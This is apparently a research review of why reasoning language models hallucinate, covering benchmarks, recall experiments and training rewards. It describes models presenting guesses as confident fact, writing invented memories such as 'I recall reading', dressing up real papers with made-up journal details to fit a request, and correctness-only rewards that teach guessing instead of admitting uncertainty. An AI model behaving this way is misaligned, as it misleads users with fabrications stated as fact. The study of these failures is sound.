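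In their example of flaw repetition, which concerns a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero kept rewording one invented quotation and never reached an answer. This lowers its accuracy, but a user would have seen no answer rather than a falsehood stated as fact. Some of the steep drops in accuracy after reinforcement learning alone may come from failures of this kind.

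The mismatch example is closer to source confusion. When asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled Qwen model settled in its chain of thought on the jazz musician Freddie Keppard, but added that it was "not entirely confident". Its answer then said that Fred Hager had founded the group and didn't mention any doubt. (Yao and colleagues list Keppard as correct, though the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

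They next tested whether the models' confidence still matched their accuracy. They put each question to a model ten times and measured its confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. If seven of the ten agreed, confidence was 70%. Expected calibration error is the average gap between this confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

The score, where lower is better, fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. It rose by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero, by 0.073 for Qwen3-14B and by 0.015 for the distilled Qwen2.5-14B. These changes match the direction of the accuracy results, but GLM's final score was barely better than the distilled Qwen2.5-14B's 0.127. It was also slightly worse than the other three models' scores before their reasoning training, which ranged from 0.110 to 0.114.

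Poor calibration could come from a discrimination failure or a reporting failure, and Yao and colleagues tried to determine which. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from a model's internal activity at the last token of a question whether the model would answer correctly. If the probe succeeded, that activity must contain some information about the model's uncertainty, even where its answers didn't show it. They report that probe accuracy fell sharply in the models with incomplete training, to 34.4% in DeepMath-Zero and 15.5% in MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, and take this to mean that training had partly destroyed that information.

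The numbers can't support that conclusion. Nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA. A probe that always predicted "correct" would get about the same figures, so either the probe learned nothing or the table contains the wrong numbers. A yes-or-no classifier that is right 15.5% of the time would also be right 84.5% of the time with its answers reversed, so the low score doesn't show that the information is gone.

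If reasoning training caused errors by overwriting stored facts, the models whose weights changed most should have lost the most facts. On average, GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights changed nearly 300 times as much as DeepMath-Zero's. Yet GLM gained 2.7 points on TriviaQA, while DeepMath-Zero lost 20.1, more than a third of its correct answers. Such a small change to DeepMath-Zero's weights is unlikely to have erased that many facts. It seems more likely that the facts are still in the weights and the model has become worse at producing them, although Yao and colleagues didn't test whether the facts were still encoded, the way Calderon and colleagues did.

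### A model that stopped refusing

Yao and colleagues left out abstention, but a much smaller study, the 2026 workshop paper *The Character of Confabulation*, includes it. The paper uses a distinction that Michael Kopelman drew in 1987 between two kinds of false memory in patients with Korsakoff's syndrome or Alzheimer's disease. Spontaneous confabulation is a confident, elaborate and coherent story, while provoked confabulation is a shorter wrong answer to a direct question.

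The study measures this in three ways from a model's output. It uses how sharply the model favours each token it writes as a proxy for confident delivery, the amount of elaboration as a proxy for storytelling, and the gap between stated and actual confidence as a proxy for failed self-monitoring. It then uses all three to sort each response into one of six categories. The sorting agreed well with 50 examples labelled by hand (κ = 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

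The model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, answered TriviaQA questions with reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, it refused 69% of the time and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it never refused, got 17% right and confabulated in 66% of cases (29% spontaneously and 37% under provocation).

This differs from what happened between o1 and o3. With reasoning off, the small model attempted 31% of the questions and got about 90% of those wrong. With reasoning on, it got at most 83% of its attempts wrong. Its error rate per attempt fell slightly, if anything, and it gave more false answers because it stopped refusing to answer.

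The study has the right design, since only the reasoning setting changes, but it used only 200 responses in all. If half came from each setting, "3% right" means three answers. The model is also hundreds of times smaller than DeepSeek-R1. Its developers had trained it to reason before answering, so turning reasoning off put it in an unfamiliar situation, and some of the refusals may come from that rather than from caution.

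### Scores in late 2026

Today's leading models know far more than any of these. The most useful current test for this question is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, because it counts wrong answers separately from refusals. Its questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. With $c$ for the share of questions a model gets right and $w$ for the share it gets wrong, the two main measures are

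$$\text{net score} = 100\,(c - w), \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{1 - c}$$

A refusal doesn't lower the net score. Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. OpenAI calculated o3's rate as a share of all questions, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. By Artificial Analysis' definition, o3's PersonQA rate would be 80% and o1's 30%.

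When the test came out in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude 4.1 Opus led because it hallucinated less, while GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 came next mainly because they answered more questions correctly. Later results for the model with the highest accuracy at the time show how much has changed. Subtracting the net score from the percentage correct gives the percentage wrong, to within about a point.

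| Results from | Model and effort setting | Correct | Net score | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, extra high | 57% | 20 | 37% | 39% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 67% | 43 | 24% | 26% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% | 13% |

All three are reasoning models on high settings, and false answers fell by two thirds in eight months. An easier test can't explain the drop, because the October 2026 version removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain it. Some of the questions are public, but at the October launch 86 models did about equally well on the public and private ones.

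These models answer about as often as o3 did. Right and wrong answers add up to 94% of questions for GPT-5.5 and 91% for both Claude models, compared with 92% for o3 on PersonQA. The newer models give fewer false answers because they get more questions right, not because they decline much more often. Out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.2 fails to answer 21 correctly, and it gives a wrong answer to 12 of those instead of declining. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the series, had the same profile. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on its release, reports that it ranked first for accuracy and fifteenth for avoiding hallucination.

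Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, has a hallucination rate of 4% on its medium setting, the lowest on the December list, so it answers at most 4 of every hundred questions incorrectly. The tradeoff is that it also answers fewer correctly. The top three net scores, 64 to 67, all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, so Carbon scored no higher than 64 and can't have answered more than about two thirds of the questions correctly.

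A low hallucination rate also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of zero. In Artificial Analysis' September results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model without reasoning, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Other tests mostly point the same way, though they are less complete. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 about 46%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card. These figures again measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the models answered the remaining questions wrongly or declined to answer. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

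False claims are much rarer in everyday use than on tests built to be hard. AIgazine summarises OpenAI's results on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, where a grading model with web access checked the responses. Error rates rose from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell with GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of claims that were incorrect went from about 1.1% to 1.5% and then 0.8%, and the share of responses with at least one major error went from 7.3% to 8.8% and then 5.8%.

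### Which version of the claim survives

The broad claim that reasoning models fabricate more than others still circulates. In a blog post comparing current models, CodingFleet claims that reasoning modes multiply hallucination two to three times "across all model families". The post draws partly on AA-Omniscience and partly on a test by the company Vectara, which checks whether a summary sticks to its source document. Straying from a document in the context and inventing a fact that the weights don't hold are different failures, and a model can be prone to only one of them.

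The claim is also hard to reconcile with Artificial Analysis' April 2026 results, in which the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate. By December, reasoning models had both the highest net scores and the lowest hallucination rates. These results don't prove that reasoning reduces fabrication, because the reasoning models are also the newest and the ones their developers have worked on hardest. The top entries also all use some reasoning, so they can only be used to compare more reasoning with less.

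The claim has better support if it is limited to models with incomplete training. Models that had only reinforcement learning, or only distillation, mostly got fewer factual questions right than their non-reasoning counterparts. Yao and colleagues' figures don't show how many of the lost correct answers became false statements and how many became loops or refusals.

The version of this claim that has held up best is about models' willingness to answer. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The same thing happened between OpenAI's o1 and o3 more than a year earlier. A new reasoning model can recall at least as many facts as its predecessor and still tell users more falsehoods, because it answers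 questions its predecessor would have declined.

It is much less certain that reasoning causes this. Both pairs compare one reasoning model with another, and the only study here that switched reasoning on and off while counting refusals used one very small model. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 both reason before they answer, but Carbon almost always holds back when it lacks the right answer and Fable 5.2 does so less than half the time, so something other than reasoning itself must account for that difference.

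## What does thinking first do to the recall of a single fact?

When a model answers the same questions with reasoning on and then off, its weights hold the same facts both times, so any change in its answers must come from what it does before answering.

Thinking first helps a model recall a single fact, even though nobody can deduce a fact such as whom a novelist married. The reason it helps is less obvious than in arithmetic, where each line of a chain of thought gives the next line something to work with. The way thinking helps recall also leads to false answers.

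### Answers that appear only after thinking

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on 2,000 questions, with reasoning on and off. Half came from SimpleQA Verified and half from EntityQuestions, whose questions are built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" Nearly all the questions are about a single fact and need no intermediate step.

They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a question are correct, the estimate is

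$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 3 correct answers out of 100, pass@1 is 3%, pass@10 is 27% and pass@100 is 100%. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gap between the two modes often widened as $k$ grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the score at some values of $k$. If reasoning only made a model give its existing answers more reliably, the gap should have closed as $k$ grew.

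However, a high pass@100 doesn't prove recall. A model that guesses a different year each time will eventually name the right one, and pass@100 counts that as a success even if the other 99 answers are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem in EntityQuestions by choosing questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as people's names, but it remains in SimpleQA Verified, where some questions ask for a year.

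### What empty text can do

To find out which part of the chain of thought helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Single-answer accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain didn't come just from being in reasoning mode. Each additional token gives the model more computation, which it seems to use even when the text contains nothing relevant to the question. However, on SimpleQA Verified, the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

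With its own chains of thought, the model got 27.9% and 56.9% right, on a slightly smaller set of questions. Filler therefore accounts for most of the improvement in single answers. The content of the chain seems to matter more for answers that appear only after many tries, where filler never did as well as real reasoning.

This makes a chain of thought a less complete record of effort than it looks. Asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with it. In its chain, the model only restated the question and planned a search. It also answered 2018 when given filler of the same length. The chain doesn't show whether the model recalled the year or guessed it, and an improvement of one year could also be luck.

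### The tenth King of Nepal

Real reasoning chains often list facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues call the benefit of these facts factual priming, by analogy with people, who recall a concept more easily after thinking of a related one. To test it, they extracted the facts from each chain, deleted any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with its reasoning turned off.

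Their example is the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?"

1. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answers Jitari Malla, which is wrong.
2. With reasoning on, it lists the kings in order and answers Birendra, which is right.
3. The experimenters delete the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and supply the other nine. With reasoning off, the model now answers Birendra.
4. They replace the list with filler of the same length. The model answers Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, who was the seventh king.

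On both sets of questions, lists of facts worked better than filler of equal length. On EntityQuestions, the list alone worked as well as the full reasoning chain.

The example also shows how closely recall and inference can mix. The ninth king's name may prompt the tenth's, which is recall, but the model also has to count, which is closer to inference. Both depend on the list, so if the model had left out one king, it would have given Dipendra, Birendra's successor, as the tenth, and the answer would have looked just as well founded.

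### When the facts along the way are false

Gekhman and colleagues next had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check every fact in every chain. Chains with only correct facts led to a right answer 41.4% of the time on SimpleQA Verified and 71.1% on EntityQuestions. For chains with at least one false fact, the figures were 26.4% and 32.2%.

Hard questions alone could produce this gap, because a model with little information about a subject will get both the details and the answer wrong. The checker adds to the problem because it was instructed to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, and evidence will be missing more often for obscure subjects.

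The researchers therefore compared chains written for the same question. For questions with at least ten chains of each kind, they plotted the success rate of chains with a false fact against that of clean chains. If false facts made no difference, the fitted line should have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If the line passes close to the origin, a question that clean chains answer correctly 60% of the time is answered correctly about 50% of the time by chains with a false fact. This drop is much smaller than the overall drop on EntityQuestions, from 71.1% to 32.2%, which suggests that most of the overall drop came from some questions being harder than others.

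Chance may explain part of what remains. Each success rate is an estimate, sometimes from only ten chains, and random error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line. If false facts had no effect and the true rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, ordinary regression would give a slope of about 0.83 with ten clean chains per question and 0.96 with fifty, instead of 1. Most questions probably had more than ten, so a real difference is likely, but it may be smaller than the slopes suggest.

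The comparison also doesn't show that the false fact caused the wrong answer. It holds the question fixed, but two chains for the same question can diverge from the first line, and a model that already leans towards the wrong answer may write false facts that support it. To establish the cause, an experimenter would have to insert a false fact into a chain and let the model continue. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses this design for mathematics. Another model invents a false theorem or definition, introduced with words such as "I remember that", which is then inserted into the reasoning. The same could be done with false facts about birthplaces and spouses.

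False facts in the reasoning don't always lead to a wrong answer, either. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that in chains ending in a correct answer, up to 55% of the sentences were hallucinated, depending on the model. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning before it was true.

### Whether there was anything to recall

Calderon and colleagues come closest to separating recall from inference, because they use the completion test described earlier to check whether a model has encoded a fact before examining how thinking affects its recall. They count a fact as known only if the model usually answers four questions about it correctly, two in the original direction (who was the bassist in this band?) and two in reverse (which band did this bassist form?).

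The study covered 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but couldn't recall about 25–33% of them without thinking. With thinking, that fell to 11–12%. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but couldn't be recalled directly, compared with 5–20% of those that weren't encoded.

We'd expect this difference if thinking helps a model find what it has stored. Inference could also produce some of the difference, since a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need for a good guess. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this but consider recall the simpler explanation for questions that need no deduction.

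The evidence is stronger against a third possibility, that thinking only makes answers more varied and so more likely to be right at least once in eight tries. In the models trained to reason, thinking also raised the number of questions they answered correctly nearly every time. The Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason, mostly became less consistent. Models may therefore need training in reasoning before thinking reliably helps recall, although these models also differed in other ways.

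These rates would have a different effect on obscure subjects. Of 100 facts like those in the test, a leading model has encoded 97 but can't directly recall 30 of them. If thinking lets the model answer half of those 30 and a tenth of the 3 it never encoded, it adds 15 recalled facts and almost no inferred ones. Now suppose the model has encoded only 20 of 100 facts about little-known chemists and can't directly recall 10 of those. At the same rates, thinking adds 5 recalled facts and 8 inferred ones, and the model still gets wrong or declines to answer the other 72 facts it hasn't encoded. The numbers for the chemists are invented, but they show how thinking could mainly aid recall on familiar subjects and mainly produce guesses on unfamiliar ones.

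Training can improve this kind of thinking. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Melody Ma and John Hewitt first added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. Recall improved by 0.8 points on average, which suggests that the models' default reasoning wasn't the best they could produce for recall. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B with rewards for correct trivia answers. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA, a change that could be due to chance. The gains may differ because the model had stored many of the TriviaQA answers and few of the SimpleQA ones.

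The reasoning didn't look consistently better after training. Often the model gave the right answer earlier in the chain, and Ma and Hewitt note that it sometimes seems to just guess more accurately. Their scores don't show whether the model is guessing or recalling better.

### Losing an answer, or finding the nerve to give one

Thinking can also make a model get a fact wrong that it would otherwise have recalled correctly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared answers from Qwen3 models with thinking off and on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, thinking corrected wrong answers on 11.7% of TriviaQA questions and made correct answers wrong on 7.5%. That 7.5% is about one in seven of the questions the model had answered correctly without thinking. The reasoning before these new errors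 often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Some of the changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently even in the same mode.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) counted refusals separately for five models with thinking off and on. Its figures show whether thinking changes how often a model declines to answer, which the results above don't. The table gives the figures for 800 SimpleQA questions, and the last column is calculated from the others. Thinking can't be turned off completely in GPT-5 mini, so its first figure is for the minimal setting.

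| Model | Attempted | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% → 62.7% | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.7% → 87.9% | 12.6% → 28.6% | 29.1% → 59.3% | 70% → 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.5% → 73.8% | 23.0% → 27.8% | 37.5% → 46.0% | 62% → 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% → 33.3% | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 95% → 90% |
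| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% → 36.5% | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 92% → 91% |

Thinking made two of the models answer more often and three less often. The share of attempts that were wrong hardly changed, except in GPT-5 mini. So thinking doesn't consistently raise or lower the number of false answers a model gives. In these models, the change depended mostly on whether thinking made them answer more or less often.

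Zhao and colleagues also gave 12 models more time to think, telling most of them to answer only when sure. Accuracy rarely improved steadily, and several models made more false statements. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, rose by 25 percentage points between low and high effort. At low effort, the model had declined to answer 95% of the questions it newly got wrong. Grok-3 mini made slightly fewer errors at high effort, but 93% of the errors it avoided became refusals rather than correct answers.

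### From "maybe" to "I recall reading"

One of the chains shows how a refusal can turn into a false memory. Zhao and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. The correct year is 1993. At low reasoning effort, the model considered 2012, noted that it was uncertain and answered "I don't know".

At high effort, the model began with 2008 and 2004. It then wrote that AAAI had named its first fellows in 2001, which can't be true if Mylopoulos became one in 1993. From then on it considered no year before 2001. Next it suggested "maybe in 2005", and soon it wrote "I recall reading" a sentence that gave that year. It then described the list of fellows on AAAI's website, which it said included Mylopoulos under 2005, wrote that it was "fairly sure", and answered 2005.

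The model couldn't look anything up, so it went from "maybe" to "fairly sure" about 2005 without any outside evidence. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. In their other example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked what bond was set for Jeffrey Epstein on a date in 2006. A summary of its reasoning describes a "mental simulation" of a search and then reports that several news sources agree on $2 million. The correct figure was $3,000. Both cases were hand-picked, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

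### Changing a fact to fit the request

A model may also alter a fact because of what the user asked for. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for famous journal articles on computer science topics, though much of the field's best-known work appears at conferences. Each model produced 250 references with substantial reasoning and 250 with little or none.

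| References that were | GPT-5.2, reasoning off → on | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning minimal → high |
|---|---|---|
| Real, but openly not from a journal | 74.8% → 13.2% | 66.0% → 26.0% |
| Real, but falsely presented as journal articles | 4.8% → 10.8% | 6.8% → 12.8% |
| Invented | 8.0% → 10.8% | 6.0% → 12.0% |

With reasoning on, one of the models listed a real paper, Autoformer, under *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, with volume and page numbers. The paper had appeared at the NeurIPS conference. Niimi infers that the model had stored the true venue, because the paper is widely cited, but didn't test this. If so, the model mixed a recalled title and authors with invented details that fitted the request, and presented both in the same way.

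Niimi describes the overall result as a trade-off between following the instruction and telling the truth, but the table also shows an improvement. The share of references that fall into none of its three rows rose from about 12% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from 21% to 49% for Gemini. These should mostly be real journal articles, though some may contain smaller errors. GPT-5.2's increase in invented references, from 20 to 27, could be chance. The prompt also required ten complete references and didn't allow "I don't know" as an answer, so the study can't show what the models would have done if they had been allowed to give fewer.

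### How a guess becomes a premise

These results suggest that a model writes down a guess and then reads the guess as if it were information from someone else, a mechanism we can call read-back.

A simple calculation shows why this could make a model more confident. In ordinary writing, "I recall reading that he was elected in 2005" is good evidence for 2005, because people mostly write it after reading something of the kind. Suppose such a sentence is $L$ times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. A reader who meets $n$ of them and treats each as independent evidence should update as follows:

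$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times L^{n}$$

If a model starts out giving 2005 a 20% chance and $L$ is 4, one such sentence raises it to 50%, two to 80% and three to 94%. But the model wrote all three sentences based on the original 20% estimate, so they contain no new evidence, and updating on them mistakenly counts the same estimate four times. The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that models update this way.

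Some parts of the mechanism have direct support. Text in the chain affects the answer, as the list of Nepalese kings shows. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests this by planting thoughts in a model's reasoning, such as an instruction to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists, and then asking the model whether they influenced its answer. The planted thoughts changed the answers, but the models didn't acknowledge the influence.

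There is also evidence that one false claim leads to another. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied cases in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave a false answer and then made further false claims to justify it. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models often had the information needed to reject the claims but didn't use it when justifying an earlier answer.

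Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect in longer answers by Qwen3 models. A claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be false if the claim before it was false, and the ratio rose with model size. The models' uncertainty about the next word jumped when a false claim began but fell by half within one token, while their disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half.

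Reading a chain of thought can also make a model more likely to accept the answer that follows. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) had models judge whether answers were correct, with and without the reasoning behind them. The reasoning misled them whether it was their own or another model's. This fits read-back, in which the wording persuades the model regardless of who wrote it.

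*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) gives the clearest example of a model treating its own content as given. The experimenters asked a small reasoning model for a haiku about a quark and planted the concept "antibiotic" in the model. It wrote in its chain of thought that the user had asked about a quark but then "corrected themselves", and it produced a haiku about antibiotics. The user had made no correction. This is a failure of reality monitoring, but not a pure case of read-back, because the planted concept may have produced both the invented correction and the haiku.

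It is unclear why the model moved from "maybe" to "I recall" in the Mylopoulos chain. It may have become more confident because it read its own claims as memories, or it may have settled on 2005 early and written "I recall reading" only because people use such phrases when they defend an answer. An experimenter could test this by stopping the chain at "maybe in 2005", changing those words to "I recall reading that it was 2005" in half the copies, and letting the model finish every copy. If the first explanation is right, the model should answer 2005 more often and refuse less often in the edited copies.

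## Does rewarding correct answers teach models to guess?

When asked about John Mylopoulos, gpt-oss-20b said "I don't know" at low effort and gave a wrong year at high effort. Training that gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else would score both replies 0. A lucky guess at the year would have scored 1, so under this rule guessing never scores worse than saying "I don't know" and sometimes scores better.

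Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive the later stages of training because developers want their models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Most tests have no penalty for wrong answers, so a model can raise its score by guessing when it doesn't know.

### When guessing pays

Let $p$ be the chance that a model's best answer is right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, answering has an expected score of $p$ and abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero, even when $p$ is 1 in 365, as when guessing a stranger's birthday.

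Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for errors. Each test question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target $t$, because a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$E = p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points from answering, so it should say "I don't know" and take the zero. With an 80% chance it can expect +0.2 and should answer.

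The question has to include the target because no single level of caution is best for every purpose. Given the target, the same model can adjust its caution and do well at both $t = 0.5$ and $t = 0.9$. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalties in the main benchmarks, not in separate hallucination tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at best.

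Kalai and colleagues' argument is about incentives, and they didn't train a model to test it. The group scoring that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero shows how the incentive could act during training. If one of 16 attempts at a question is correct, ten are wrong and five are "I don't know", the correct attempt scores about +3.87 and the other 15 each score about −0.26, so training discourages refusals as much as errors. If none of the 16 is correct, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question.

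Rewarding correctness therefore discourages refusals on questions the model sometimes gets right, but it never directly favours a wrong answer over a refusal. For the model to start guessing on questions it can't answer at all, the habit of answering has to carry over from questions it sometimes gets right.

### The hallucination tax

The habit does seem to spread. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all answerable. With every problem, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but they rewarded only correct solutions.

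They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, two mathematical and one factual. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and test, the trained model refused at most 2% of the time, and in the other three it refused 8%, 9% and 16% of the time. The models hadn't refused much before this training either. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate, for example, fell from 30% to 8% on UMWP, a set of word problems that people had labelled unanswerable.

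Song and colleagues call this loss of refusals the "hallucination tax". To reduce it, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" as a response to those. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, for instance by deleting a condition that the solution needs. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged 87% of the modifications correct. The table compares each model after ordinary training and after training on the mixture.

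| Model | Refused, unanswerable maths (UMWP) | Refused, unanswerable factual questions (SelfAware) | Correct, school maths (GSM8K) | Correct, competition maths (AMC 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

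Accuracy mostly fell by 0 to 5 points. The larger drops on AMC 2023 are uncertain because that test has only 40 questions. The smallest model barely learned to refuse mathematics problems when 10% of the training mixture was unanswerable. At 30%, its average refusal rate across the three tests rose to about 90% without a clear loss of accuracy. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced other models' accuracy more. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

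The 94% on SelfAware is the most striking result, because the model had practised refusing only mathematics problems, but it doesn't show whether the model can tell unanswerable factual questions from answerable ones. Song and colleagues used only unanswerable questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located, and tested no answerable factual ones, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. The mathematics results are more informative because they cover both kinds of question. Qwen2.5-7B refused 81% of the unanswerable word problems and at most 12% of GSM8K, since it got 88% right.

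The refusals may also depend on the instruction that came with every question. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained with an "I don't know" instruction in half of its prompts. When the test prompts didn't include the instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. People rarely add such an instruction when they ask a chatbot a factual question.

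### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention on a much wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some that have false premises, concern events after the model's training, or leave out essential information. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

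Two reasoning models, a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Qwen called s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than their non-reasoning counterparts. They abstained less even on mathematics and science, the subjects their reasoning training had covered. Giving s1.1 more thinking tokens made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another.

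Both models behind the 24% figure learned to reason by imitating example chains, so they may have copied their teachers' habit of always answering. That is a different cause from a correctness reward, even if such rewards gave the teachers the habit. The figure is therefore weaker evidence against correctness rewards than it is often taken to be. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Its abstention mostly improved during supervised training and preference training, then fell after reinforcement learning with a correctness reward. But for questions with missing context, abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised training, before any reward for correct answers.

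Kirichenko and colleagues also found more expressions of doubt in the reasoning models' chains of thought than in their final answers. A model could write that a problem lacked a number, then supply one and answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain made both kinds of model abstain more, with no significant rise in unnecessary abstentions.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

If rewards cause the guessing, different rewards should reduce it. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. For comparison, the same models were also trained with a reward that treated abstentions as errors. The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without retrieved documents. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

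| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| | Correctness only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 63% |
| | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| | Correctness only | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
| | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |

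The correctness reward nearly eliminated refusals but barely changed the error rate per attempt, so the models gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Similarly, o3 attempted more questions than o1 on PersonQA and gave more of both.

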